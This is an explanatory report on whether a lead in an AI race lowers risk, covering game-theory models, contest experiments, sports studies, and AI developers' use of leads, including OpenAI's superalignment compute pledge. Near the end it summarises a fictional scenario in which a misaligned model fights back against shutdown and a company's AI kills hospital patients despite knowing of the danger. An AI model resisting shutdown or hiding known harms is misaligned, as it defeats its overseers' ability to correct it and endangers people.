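So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. AI companies often have more advanced models internally than they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's progress stays hidden until it is deployed after a fixed delay. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret. If safety rises at half of top speed, a two-year delay would let the firm build a one-year lead before its rival noticed. The rival could respond by racing, but it couldn't catch up if the first firm kept racing.

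A longer delay therefore makes cheating more profitable. In the example, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about eight years at a yearly risk of 8%, about two years at 6%, and between two and three months at 5.1%. Below 5%, pacing is impossible with any delay, and above 10%, it survives however long the delay is. These limits depend on invented profit rates, but they show that secrecy matters most when the firms have only a weak reason to hold back.

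Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from letting an outside evaluator follow its internal research, because this would shorten the delay. In the one-shot models, by contrast, learning that a rival is close can lead both developers to cut their precautions. Openness helps more in a race that unfolds over time because each firm can hold back as long as the other does, and respond if it doesn't.

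### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader can also try to persuade the laggard to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies a bargain in which the laggard stops its research in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries.

In their model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge, which benefits them in every period. Any new discovery may be a breakthrough that gives a lasting advantage to the first state to make it and leaves the other worse off. Research can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the bargain, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. Accidents become less frequent because only one state is experimenting, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested. If either state breaks the agreement,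 both go back to racing.

Whether the two states cooperate depends on the gap between them. A laggard that is close behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of making the breakthrough itself, while a leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because it has little to fear from a race. In one example, the states can cooperate only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses if the gap is one, and the leader refuses if it is three or more.

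In that example, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, which gives the winner a payoff of 1 per period and the loser a payoff of −4. If the loser's payoff were only −1, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would never offer it. Higher stakes can therefore help cooperation by giving the leader more reason to keep a rival out of the race.

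In this example, ordinary discoveries are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race, however wide the gap. If they were worth less, a laggard far enough behind would give up without being offered anything, so a wide lead alone would prevent a race.

Paying the laggard to stay out can be less reliable than sharing technology. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, and the laggard may eventually be too far behind to return, leaving the leader no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

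Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. It can hold when the laggard is able to do research in secret, if the breakthrough is far enough away or accidents are harmful enough. It can also hold when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, if the leader shares something on a fixed schedule.

Their main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first drafts by the United States and the Soviet Union dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

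Other influences, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies, helped limit the spread of weapons. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some scholars don't regard the treaty as a trade of this kind, and they cite evidence that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The same problem could arise with AI if the ordinary knowledge a leader shared also brought the laggard closer to the breakthrough.

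### When a lead lowers the risk

The three models differ in what a laggard can do and in what a leader gives up by holding back, so the value of a lead depends on different conditions in each.

| Model | A lead lowers the risk if | A lead fails to help, or raises the risk, if |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Not Guaranteed*: states choose when to deploy | Enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to gain by cutting corners | Enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning by deploying early |
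| Fudenberg and Koh: firms choose how fast to advance | The danger is great enough for the leader to slow down even if its rival keeps racing | The danger is small, so both race at any gap, or it is moderate and the lead is too wide for the leader to give up |
| Stafford and Trager: the leader can share technology | Ordinary discoveries are worth little and the gap is wide, or they are worth more, the stakes are high and the gap is moderate | The laggard is close enough to prefer racing, or a distant laggard keeps racing and the leader won't share |

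## Laboratory experiments on unequal contests

Outside the laboratory, a contestant that is ahead usually differs from its rivals in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the lead. In a laboratory, experimenters can decide who is strong, tell both players what the prize is worth and measure effort as money spent. They can then change only the gap between the players. Their results support the first step of the safety argument, that the laggard cuts back, more strongly than the second, that the leader eases off.

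### Stronger and weaker opponents

March and Sahm had 192 students in Munich play 30 rounds of a lottery contest against randomly chosen opponents. In each round, each student had 600 points to keep or spend on tickets. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, in the last 10. Every point bought one ticket in half the sessions, while in the other half one player in each pair got two tickets per point. The table compares the theory's predictions with average spending after the students had some practice.

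| Player | Prize of 200: predicted | Prize of 200: actual | Prize of 1,000: predicted | Prize of 1,000: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either player in an even contest | 50 | 60.3 | 250 | 260.3 |
| Weaker player in an uneven contest | 44.4 | 54.0 | 222.2 | 191.2 |
| Stronger player in an uneven contest | 44.4 | 58.7 | 222.2 | 259.0 |

In theory, both players should spend 11% less in the uneven contest. With the large prize, only the weaker players cut back noticeably, by 27%. With the small prize, the weaker players cut back by 10%, but this drop was statistically significant only after March and Sahm allowed for differences between the students, such as age and gender.

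The experiment gives good evidence that weaker players cut back, but it can't rule out that stronger players do too. With the large prize, stronger players' spending fell by an estimated 1.4 points, with a standard error of 21.5, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 44 points to a rise of about 41. An 11% cut would be a fall of 29 points, which is within that range.

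A wider gap should make any drop in effort easier to detect, because the predicted drop is 36% at four tickets to one. March and Sahm report that Rockenbach and Waligora, who gave players different costs, found no fall in the stronger players' effort at a two-to-one advantage, but found that both players' effort fell at four to one. Fonseca found that both players reduced their effort at seven to three, though the prize was only £0.20.

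Individual reactions can also differ widely from the average. In March and Sahm's large-prize contests, spending varied much more among weaker players than among stronger ones, with standard deviations of 209 and 141 points. *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021) describes players with lower ability as volatile, "either giving up or matching their opponents". When laggards cut their effort by a quarter on average, some may therefore be quitting while others don't slow down at all.

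Researchers disagree about how well the wider body of experiments supports the discouragement effect. March and Sahm cite *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* as evidence that the results are mixed. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, cite the same survey as evidence that a large body of experiments supports the effect. Researchers agree more that people overspend. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that effort is commonly well above the theoretical prediction. With the small prize, even March and Sahm's weaker players spent more than the theory predicts for an even contest.

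### Unequal prizes, resources and head starts

The source of the inequality may matter as much as its size. In *Investing Even in Uneven Contests* (2015), Hart, Avrahami and colleagues had the same people play even and uneven contests in which losers forfeited their investment. People invested less overall when their resources were unequal, but unequal prizes made no difference. Theory predicts that in an all-pay auction, unequal prizes will draw less total effort than equal prizes with the same average.

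Hart and colleagues suggest that winning is itself motivating. If both players got equal satisfaction from winning, it would work like a loser penalty that neither can avoid, and the player with the smaller prize would have less reason to give up. The fall in investment when resources were unequal is harder to interpret, because a player with little money may want to spend more than they have. *Enlarging the market yet decreasing the profit* (2016) still counts this experiment as evidence that inequality in general lowers investment.

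People also invested more after a loss and less after a win, whether the contest was even or not. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, found a similar reaction, which they call a revenge effect. When each period had a separate prize, laggards worked harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period. When there was one large prize that also depended on past performance, laggards were intimidated instead. A laggard that can win something in the next round, such as sales of a new AI model, may therefore respond to a setback by trying harder.

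A recent experiment suggests that a head start has to be fairly large to discourage anyone. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) reports a two-stage contest in which a player's first-stage bid could give them a head start in the second. Second-stage bids rose slightly with the head start while it was small and fell once it was larger, though by less than theory predicts. Laggards who had bid more in the first stage also bid more in the second, even though they couldn't recover that money. The same tendency among leaders was not statistically significant. Laggards who have already spent heavily may be slower to quit than the models predict.

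A head start can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. In Silipo's patent-race experiment, according to the survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, players could collude instead of racing, and they often did when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. If the prize was small, cooperation usually broke down as they neared the finish. The players faced no risk of disaster, and that risk is the main reason to hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

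### Rules that help the weaker player

Llorente-Saguer and colleagues tested whether an organizer can make an uneven contest fiercer by helping the weaker player. They had 240 participants in Bonn play 40 rounds of an all-pay auction for a prize worth 180 units to one player and 60 to the other (60 units were worth €1). Some versions capped bids. A cap makes ties likely because both players may bid the maximum, so some of the capped versions also let the weaker player win most or all ties.

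| Highest bid allowed | Who wins a tie | Stronger player's bid: predicted | Actual | Weaker player's bid: predicted | Actual | Total: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Either, by coin toss | 30 | 33.3 | 10 | 12.4 | 40 | 45.7 |
| 29 | Either, by coin toss | 29 | 25.2 | 29 | 20.2 | 58 | 45.4 |
| 53 | Either, by coin toss | 30 | 35.2 | 10 | 17.5 | 40 | 52.8 |
| 53 | Weaker player, five times in six | 33.3 | 25.7 | 47 | 26.1 | 80.3 | 51.9 |
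| 53 | Weaker player, always | 23.4 | 27.0 | 45.2 | 31.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 |

The cap of 200 had no practical effect, so the first row shows an ordinary all-pay auction. Weaker players bid more than in that auction under all four other rules, although the increase was not reliable under the cap of 53 with a coin toss. Stronger players bid less under three of the four, which offset much of the gain.

Only the rule that the weaker player wins every tie clearly raised total bids, which were 27% higher than in the ordinary auction. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that the gains under the looser cap were not statistically significant, but they report a p-value of 0.006 for the 27% increase in their appendix, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the rule had no effect.

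The stronger players often bid nothing, even though almost any other bid up to 60 or the cap, whichever was lower, would have earned them more given how their opponents behaved. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues think players reasoned only a step or two ahead about what their opponents would do. A favorite able to compete may thus give up when the rules put it at a disadvantage.

The fall in the stronger player's bids could matter more than the rise in the total to someone worried about the fastest developer. But the experiment can't show how much inequality itself discourages people, because the prize was worth 180 to one player and 60 to the other in every version, with no even contest for comparison.

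### An experimental AI race

Players in these experiments don't choose between speed and safety. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave players that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. People recruited online played rival companies, and a safe move took them one step forward while an unsafe move took them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

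An unsafe move also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, whatever the opponent did. But the winner risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback.

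Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses. They expected that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time at both risk levels. At 90%, two players who always chose the unsafe move could expect only about 7 units each, compared with 59 if both always played safely.

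The researchers added the 10% version later, and its unsafe share was 64%. This share was statistically significantly different from those in the other two versions in a direct comparison, but not in the researchers' main regressions.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after these hypotheses had failed. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, the chance of playing unsafe rose from 50% to about 70%.

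The results for race position are much less clear. In the simplest analysis, players who were further ahead played unsafe slightly *more* often, though the effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han then let the effect of position depend on what both players had done in the previous round. The table converts their estimates into the change in the odds of an unsafe move for each extra step of lead. These odds are the chance of an unsafe move divided by the chance of a safe one.

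| Moves in the previous round | Change in odds, ignoring the player's first-round choice | Change in odds, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −4% | −7% |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +23% | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +28% | +23% |

Being ahead was associated with noticeably safer play only when both players had just played safe, which was a minority of cases because more than half of all moves were unsafe. Even then, the evidence is borderline. The p-value is 0.113 in the first column, 0.048 in the second, and 0.064 in a third analysis that allowed some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were further ahead tended to play less safely.

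The design makes these patterns hard to interpret, because a player can get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than their opponent. Winners therefore necessarily played unsafe more often than losers. People who liked unsafe moves also tended to end up in front, which could hide a tendency for leaders to become more careful.

A laggard who had given up on winning would still play unsafe, because the unsafe move pays 1.4 units more in every round and a player who is sure to lose has no setback to fear.

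The paper's title may still be partly right. A player who stays safe loses ground when an opponent makes an unsafe move, so players may respond strongly to such moves partly because they fear falling behind. They may also be imitating the opponent or retaliating. The paper's computer model can't separate these explanations, because its simulated players either always make the same move or copy their opponent's last one, and none reacts to the size of the gap.

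The experiment therefore supports the claim that unsafe play by one rival encourages it in the other. It is plausible that being behind causes unsafe play, but this remains unproven. Giving some players a head start at random would test this better, because they would be ahead without having taken any risks.

### From players to AI developers

The sums in these experiments were small, and people may be more willing to risk a £2 prize than a company's future. The races were also short. A player leading a nine-round game has little time to learn how a rival responds, while AI developers watch one another for years and can raise money, hire staff or change strategy.

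A setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's race also harmed only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore left out the fear of a shared disaster, which restrains laggards in most AI race models, so it may overstate how readily a laggard would take risks. It also left out the possibility that a leader would hurry to finish before a reckless rival caused a disaster.

Participants decided alone, but a company's managers, engineers and investors may disagree about how much risk to take. Like the standard models, the lottery and all-pay experiments can't show whether a leader that reduced its effort would put the savings into safety.

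## Superstars and mismatched opponents in sport and other tournaments

Professional sport offers larger prizes than laboratory experiments, and its records include who entered each event, how strong they were and how they did, so researchers can check whether athletes do worse against a much stronger rival. But they can only infer effort from performance, which also depends on nerves, luck and the conditions. The evidence that a dominant player discourages rivals is weaker than its reputation, and in the best head-to-head study, favorites did slightly better as the gap in strength widened.

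### Tiger Woods's rivals

The best-known study concerns Tiger Woods, who dominated the American professional golf tour in the early 2000s. Brown (2011) asked in *Quitters Never Win* whether other golfers played worse when Woods was in the field. A tournament usually has four rounds, and the player who takes the fewest strokes wins. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an earlier version of the study, explains that golfers can try harder by practicing more, studying the course beforehand and taking more care over each shot.

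In theory, a dominant player should discourage the rest of the field. If three equal players compete in a lottery contest for a prize worth 100, each exerts 22.2 units of effort. If one player's effort counts double, that player raises it to 24 and the other two cut theirs to 16. Prizes for lower places weaken this effect. *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017) cites two economists who say they wouldn't try at all in a race against the sprinter Usain Bolt for a single prize, but would if there were a second prize. In professional golf, the winner gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%.

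Because Woods skipped many tournaments, Brown could compare the same golfer's scores on the same course with and without him in the field, allowing for differences such as the weather and the strength of the other players. Her data included nearly 35,000 first-round scores from 269 tournaments between 1999 and 2006.

On average, golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. For players in the world's top 20, the increases were 0.6 and 1.4 strokes, respectively. That could change the result, since fewer than two strokes separate first and second place on average, according to Sports Illustrated's *Superstar Effect* (2010). *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), a University of Chicago press release, gives Brown's estimate that Woods would have won $48.4 million instead of $54.5 million between 1999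 and 2006 if his rivals had played as well as they did without him.

Woods played less well in 2003 and 2004, and the effect disappeared. This counts against the possibility that his rivals scored worse only because he chose harder tournaments, since they should then have kept scoring worse in them.

Brown also argued that a harder course would hurt weak players as much as strong ones. In the version Kellogg Insight describes, weaker golfers, who had to qualify for each tournament, scored about the same with or without Woods. The published estimates are less clear, because golfers ranked between 21st and 200th in the world took about 0.8 more strokes over a tournament when Woods played, a statistically significant difference.

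The study measures only Woods's rivals, so it can't show whether a leader eases off.

### The dispute over the golf results

In *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour* (2008), Connolly and Rendleman tested the finding from an early draft of Brown's study. They found that other players scored 0.051 strokes per round worse when Woods took part, or about 0.2 strokes in total if the same effect applied in all four rounds. They considered this too small to matter in practice, but an average across the whole field could hide a larger effect among the best players.

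In 2014, they published a comment on Brown's final article. According to Babington and colleagues, they objected that the results changed when they added tournaments Brown had left out, and when they allowed for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament. Suppose the greens are unusually difficult in a week when Woods plays, and a hundred golfers each take an extra stroke. A calculation that treats those scores as a hundred separate pieces of evidence about Woods, rather than as evidence of one difficult week, will make his effect look more certain than it is.

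Brown had partly anticipated the second objection. She reported in a footnote to the original article that her findings were similar when she grouped the scores in other ways.

Babington and colleagues then repeated the analysis with their own data. The table shows how many extra strokes top-20 players took when Woods played. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

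| Estimate for top-20 players | Extra strokes | Standard error, allowing for links between a player's scores in a season | Standard error, also allowing for links within a tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: Brown | 0.60 | 0.28 | Not given |
| First round: replication | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| First round: replication with more tournaments | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Whole tournament: Brown | 1.36 | 0.73 | Not given |
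| Whole tournament: replication | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Whole tournament: replication with more tournaments | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

The first-round effect remains in the replication, although it is borderline when the extra tournaments are included. Over the whole tournament, the estimates are close to Brown's but much less certain. With the extra tournaments and the larger standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from 0.9 fewer strokes to 3.1 more. Babington and colleagues conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect, as does the peer-reviewed version of *Do Tournaments With Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* But the range is too wide to show that Woods had no effect.

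The result also depends heavily on how well the analysis adjusts for course difficulty. Before any adjustment, top-20 players scored six strokes worse in the tournaments Woods entered. Differences between the tournaments account for nearly five of those strokes, so a small error in the adjustment could create or hide a one-stroke effect.

### Other dominant athletes

Babington and colleagues looked for the same effect in women's golf, which Annika Sörenstam dominated, and in alpine skiing, where they studied the rivals of Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. They left out swimming and sprinting because the athletes race side by side and can react to one another, so a sprinter might run faster against Usain Bolt just because there is someone to chase.

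Sörenstam's strongest rivals scored about 0.6 strokes *better* over a tournament when she played, but the margin of error was about plus or minus 1.8 strokes. Top-ranked skiers showed no clear response to Maier or Vonn.

Lower-ranked men did respond to Maier in the downhill, where many skiers crash or miss a gate. When he raced, those ranked outside the top 50 were about 8 percentage points more likely to finish, and those ranked 11th to 50th about 5 points. Babington and colleagues suggest that weaker skiers may learn from stronger ones, since downhill racers get practice runs and can study each other's routes. The skiers may also have been more cautious. Their times were about two seconds slower when Maier raced, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether they were.

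### Effort, risk and nerves

Brown found that golfers had significantly fewer very good holes and significantly fewer very bad ones when they faced Woods. Gambling on difficult shots should have produced more of both, so it probably doesn't explain why they scored worse. Golfers who can't win still have a reason to avoid gambling, because every place they drop costs them money.

Another possibility is that Woods made them nervous. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008), an earlier version of Connolly and Rendleman's paper, reports that golfers who played in the same group as Woods between 1998 and 2001 took 0.46 more strokes a round than normal. The effect on the rest of the field was much smaller. However, Babington and colleagues cite a study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo that used the tour's partly random groupings and found no such effect.

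We can't tell from Woods's slump whether his rivals were discouraged or nervous, because a struggling Woods is both easier to beat and less intimidating. When Brown told professional golfers about her findings, a few thought the problem was that players tried too hard.

A programming contest provides more direct evidence because it records what contestants do as well as how they score. Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues (2012), in *Field Evidence on Individual Behavior & Performance in Rank-Order Tournaments*, studied more than 4,000 programmers on the platform TopCoder between 2001 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and any prize money depended on their scores within a virtual room of about 20 people. TopCoder assigned them to rooms at random, so they couldn't switch rooms to avoid a superstar.

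Programmers did worse on average when their room contained more competitors, and extra superstars did more harm than other extra competitors. The response depended on skill:

- Highly skilled programmers just below the top did worst. They made more errors of logic, but Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that they worked less or took more risks.
- A small group at the very top, just below the superstars, did better when they faced more superstars. There was some evidence that they worked harder, and they made no more errors than usual.

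Without the records of effort, the first group would have looked discouraged. The study measures effort by indicators such as time spent on a problem, so it could miss a loss of concentration. Still, it suggests that a contestant who is behind may work just as hard but make more mistakes, which would be worrying in a company building dangerous technology.

### Favorites and underdogs in darts and tennis

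In a large field, the leader's response to any one rival is hard to see. Brox and Goller (2024) avoid this problem in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* by studying 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. Two players take turns throwing three darts, and neither can interfere with the other's throw. The first-round draw matches higher-ranked players with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones.

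Each game, or leg, begins with both players needing 501 points. Brox and Goller measure performance by the average score per three darts over a player's first nine darts in each leg, when both are just trying to score as much as they can. Favorites averaged 102.3 and underdogs 97.6.

The gap is the favorite's average over the previous two years divided by the underdog's. The table shows how scores change when the gap widens by five percentage points, for example from a favorite whose average is 5% better to one whose average is 10% better.

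| Player | Whole match | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | +0.29 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Underdog | −0.75 | −0.67 | −0.86 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the favorite's small fall in the second half. Favorites won two-thirds of the matches, as in the earlier lottery where the favorite's effort counts double. Both contestants cut back in that lottery, but only the underdogs' scores fit that prediction here.

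Recent form could produce the same pattern without any change in effort, because the gap depends on recent scores. A wide gap may mean that the underdog has been playing badly or the favorite well. But Brox and Goller report that the results barely change when they control for ability directly, and differences in form wouldn't explain why the favorite's improvement disappears in the second half. The favorite is often ahead by then and may be easing off, though the fall in its score is too small and uncertain to show this.

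Brox and Goller suggest two reasons why favorites do better against weak opponents. Favorites may get nervous in close matches because everyone expects them to win. Brox and Goller model this idea similarly to Bilen and Matros's 2023 study of chess. Or favorites may work harder against much weaker opponents to avoid the embarrassment of losing to them. If the first explanation is right, favorites may throw better against weak opponents because they are calmer, without trying any harder.

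Darts also provides a test of head starts, because throwing first in a match gives a player a small advantage. When the underdog threw first, the favorite was about 7 percentage points less likely to win. The underdog's average rose by 0.7 points, and the favorite's didn't clearly change. The players decide who starts by each throwing one dart at the center of the board, so an underdog who starts may just be playing well that day.

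Favorites also scored worse when they expected a stronger opponent in the next round, but underdogs showed no such response. The size of the effect on favorites is very uncertain. Each extra point in the next opponent's average lowers the favorite's score by an estimated 0.06 points in a simple comparison, but by 0.56 points in a comparison based on surprise results in other matches.

Tennis shows a similar pattern. Brox and Goller report that Brown and Minor found favorites in men's professional tennis less likely to win when a stronger opponent awaited them, and that Kleinknecht and Ulmer found the same for women. A hard match in the next round makes reaching that round less valuable, so the favorite has less to gain from winning the current match. A leader may ease off for the same reason, however far behind its current rival is.

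Boudreau and colleagues also cite earlier tennis studies in which players did worse against much better opponents. But tennis players return each other's shots, so a strong opponent makes a weaker player look worse even if both try as hard as ever.

### Business and dangerous sports

Findings from business are as mixed as those from sport. Brox and Goller cite one study in which, after some chief executives suddenly gained status, their competitors did better. In another, differences in ability among salespeople hurt a firm's performance when it paid them individually, but helped when it paid them as a team.

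Sport differs from a technology race because golfers start every tournament level. Woods was the stronger player but had no head start, and a rival who did badly against him one week could start afresh the next, whereas an AI developer that falls behind may stay behind.

Evidence from most sports also can't show what leaders do with the effort they save. Golfers or darts players who ease off have no safety work to put that effort into, and those who cut corners endanger nobody else. Skiers can give up safety for speed, but the risk is mainly to themselves.

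Motor racing is closer to the AI case because a driver who takes risks to go faster can crash into others. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, found that the difference between prizes affected drivers' safety as well as their performance. That difference is part of what drivers had to gain rather than a measure of their lead, so the finding leaves open whether drivers with a large lead drove more safely.

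## Whether AI developers spend their leads on safety

A lead gives an AI developer time and computing power that it could put into safety, but the models and experiments do not show whether it would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models to make them safer, and Anthropic says it has given up part of a lead of several months. This is some evidence that developers use their leads for safety, but neither company publishes enough about how it divides its resources to show that a larger lead results in more safety work.

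### The case for a comfortable lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known versions of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects AI that can do AI research to advance from roughly human level to well beyond it, possibly within months. Keeping such systems under control might require a developer to pause for six months, or to move much of its computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks a country two years ahead could use part of its lead this way, but one only two months ahead would have no margin for safety.

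Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could replace a lead. If two countries were close in AI capability, each would fear that the other might break the agreement and gain a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to get well ahead and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he says it did with nuclear weapons.

A short lead may allow more safety work than he suggests. Suppose two developers have equal computing power, and progress is proportional to the computing power spent on it. If the leader moves a fifth of its computing power to alignment and its rival moves none, its lead shrinks by a fifth of a month each month. A two-month lead then lasts ten months, and a two-year lead lasts ten years. A two-month lead is too short for a six-month halt but long enough for a moderate shift of resources, unless the rival is about to speed up.

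Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. If he is right, a lead does more for safety the later a developer spends it.

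Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together. None would then lose ground to the others, and they would use up only their shared lead over China. He therefore favors measures to protect that lead. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

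In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei gives another reason for wanting to be ahead. He believes that the leading company has more influence over its rivals, who copy practices that attract employees and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race as well as to be careful, and that a company can set an example from second place.

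### A lead of one month

The AI Futures Project has explored the effect of a narrow lead in its fictional scenarios. In the earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain dominates the American industry. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain shuts down its most capable model after learning that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. Any company that slows down will lose to the others, so they all keep going.

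One of those rivals, NeuroMorph, does raise safety's share of its computing power, from 4% to 9%, after a software update by its AI kills four hospital patients and its researchers discover that the AI knew of the danger. OpenBrain shows no sign of slowing down even as its lead grows. It shuts down its best model only when the president orders it to, after someone leaks an internal memo about the model's misalignment.

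The Chinese developer in the story starts more than six months behind. It steals OpenBrain's best model and, after the shutdown, overtakes the United States. The American government then transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to a more trustworthy rival, which devotes 20% of its total capacity to alignment and control.

The story is a forecast, and its creators chose how the companies would behave. It differs from *AI 2027* in a second major way, which is that the misaligned model fights back, so the narrower lead can't explain everything that goes wrong. Even so, developers in the story become more careful because of deaths, a leak and a government order, not because the leader's margin grows.

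### Leads that provoke rivals or disappear

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years could let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, and that even a few months might be decisive. If China's leaders believed this, they would have much more at stake and more reason to sabotage American projects. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. He also asks what a lead consists of, since a better model may not make up for weaknesses in manufacturing, energy or alliances.

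*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from 2024, contends that describing AI as a struggle for national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. The response to Amodei's September essay gives this some support, because it suggests that a plan to slow down while keeping a lead can look to the other side like an attempt to win. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

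A developer can also lose its lead through theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months (quoted in Axios, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). Outsiders can't easily check this prediction, because successful espionage may stay secret. He also warns that a thief who takes fewer precautions could use a stolen model to overtake its developer.

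Rivals can catch up without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner himself points out that OpenAI seemed far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but that Google was competing seriously a year and a half later.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organization RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models when such catching up would stop. In some of his simulations, technology spreads and an early lead erodes. In others, the leader uses its AI to speed up its research, or its profits to buy more computing power, and even a modest lead grows into lasting dominance. He doesn't model alignment failures, so his results don't measure how a lead affects safety.

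A leader has the strongest reason not to slow down when it expects its advantage to compound. Suppose a developer gives up one month of its lead. After a year, it will be about half a month worse off if gaps shrink by 5% a month, and about 1.8 months worse off if they grow by 5% a month. Sytsma also finds that a follower can do more to stop the leader's advantage from growing while the gap is small, so the follower has a reason to act early.

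### OpenAI after GPT-4

OpenAI had an unusually long lead with GPT-4. It released the model in March 2023, and about a year passed before a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, displaced GPT-4 at the top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it then spent more than six months making it safer before release.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic had also held back a model, delaying the first Claude by roughly six months because of doubts about its safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Claude came out, so Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

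In July 2023, while GPT-4 was still ahead, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI much smarter than people. The company was growing fast, so this fixed amount could become a much smaller share of its total. If it had secured 100 units in 2023 and later had 1,000, the full pledge of 20 units would have been 2% of the total.

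Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

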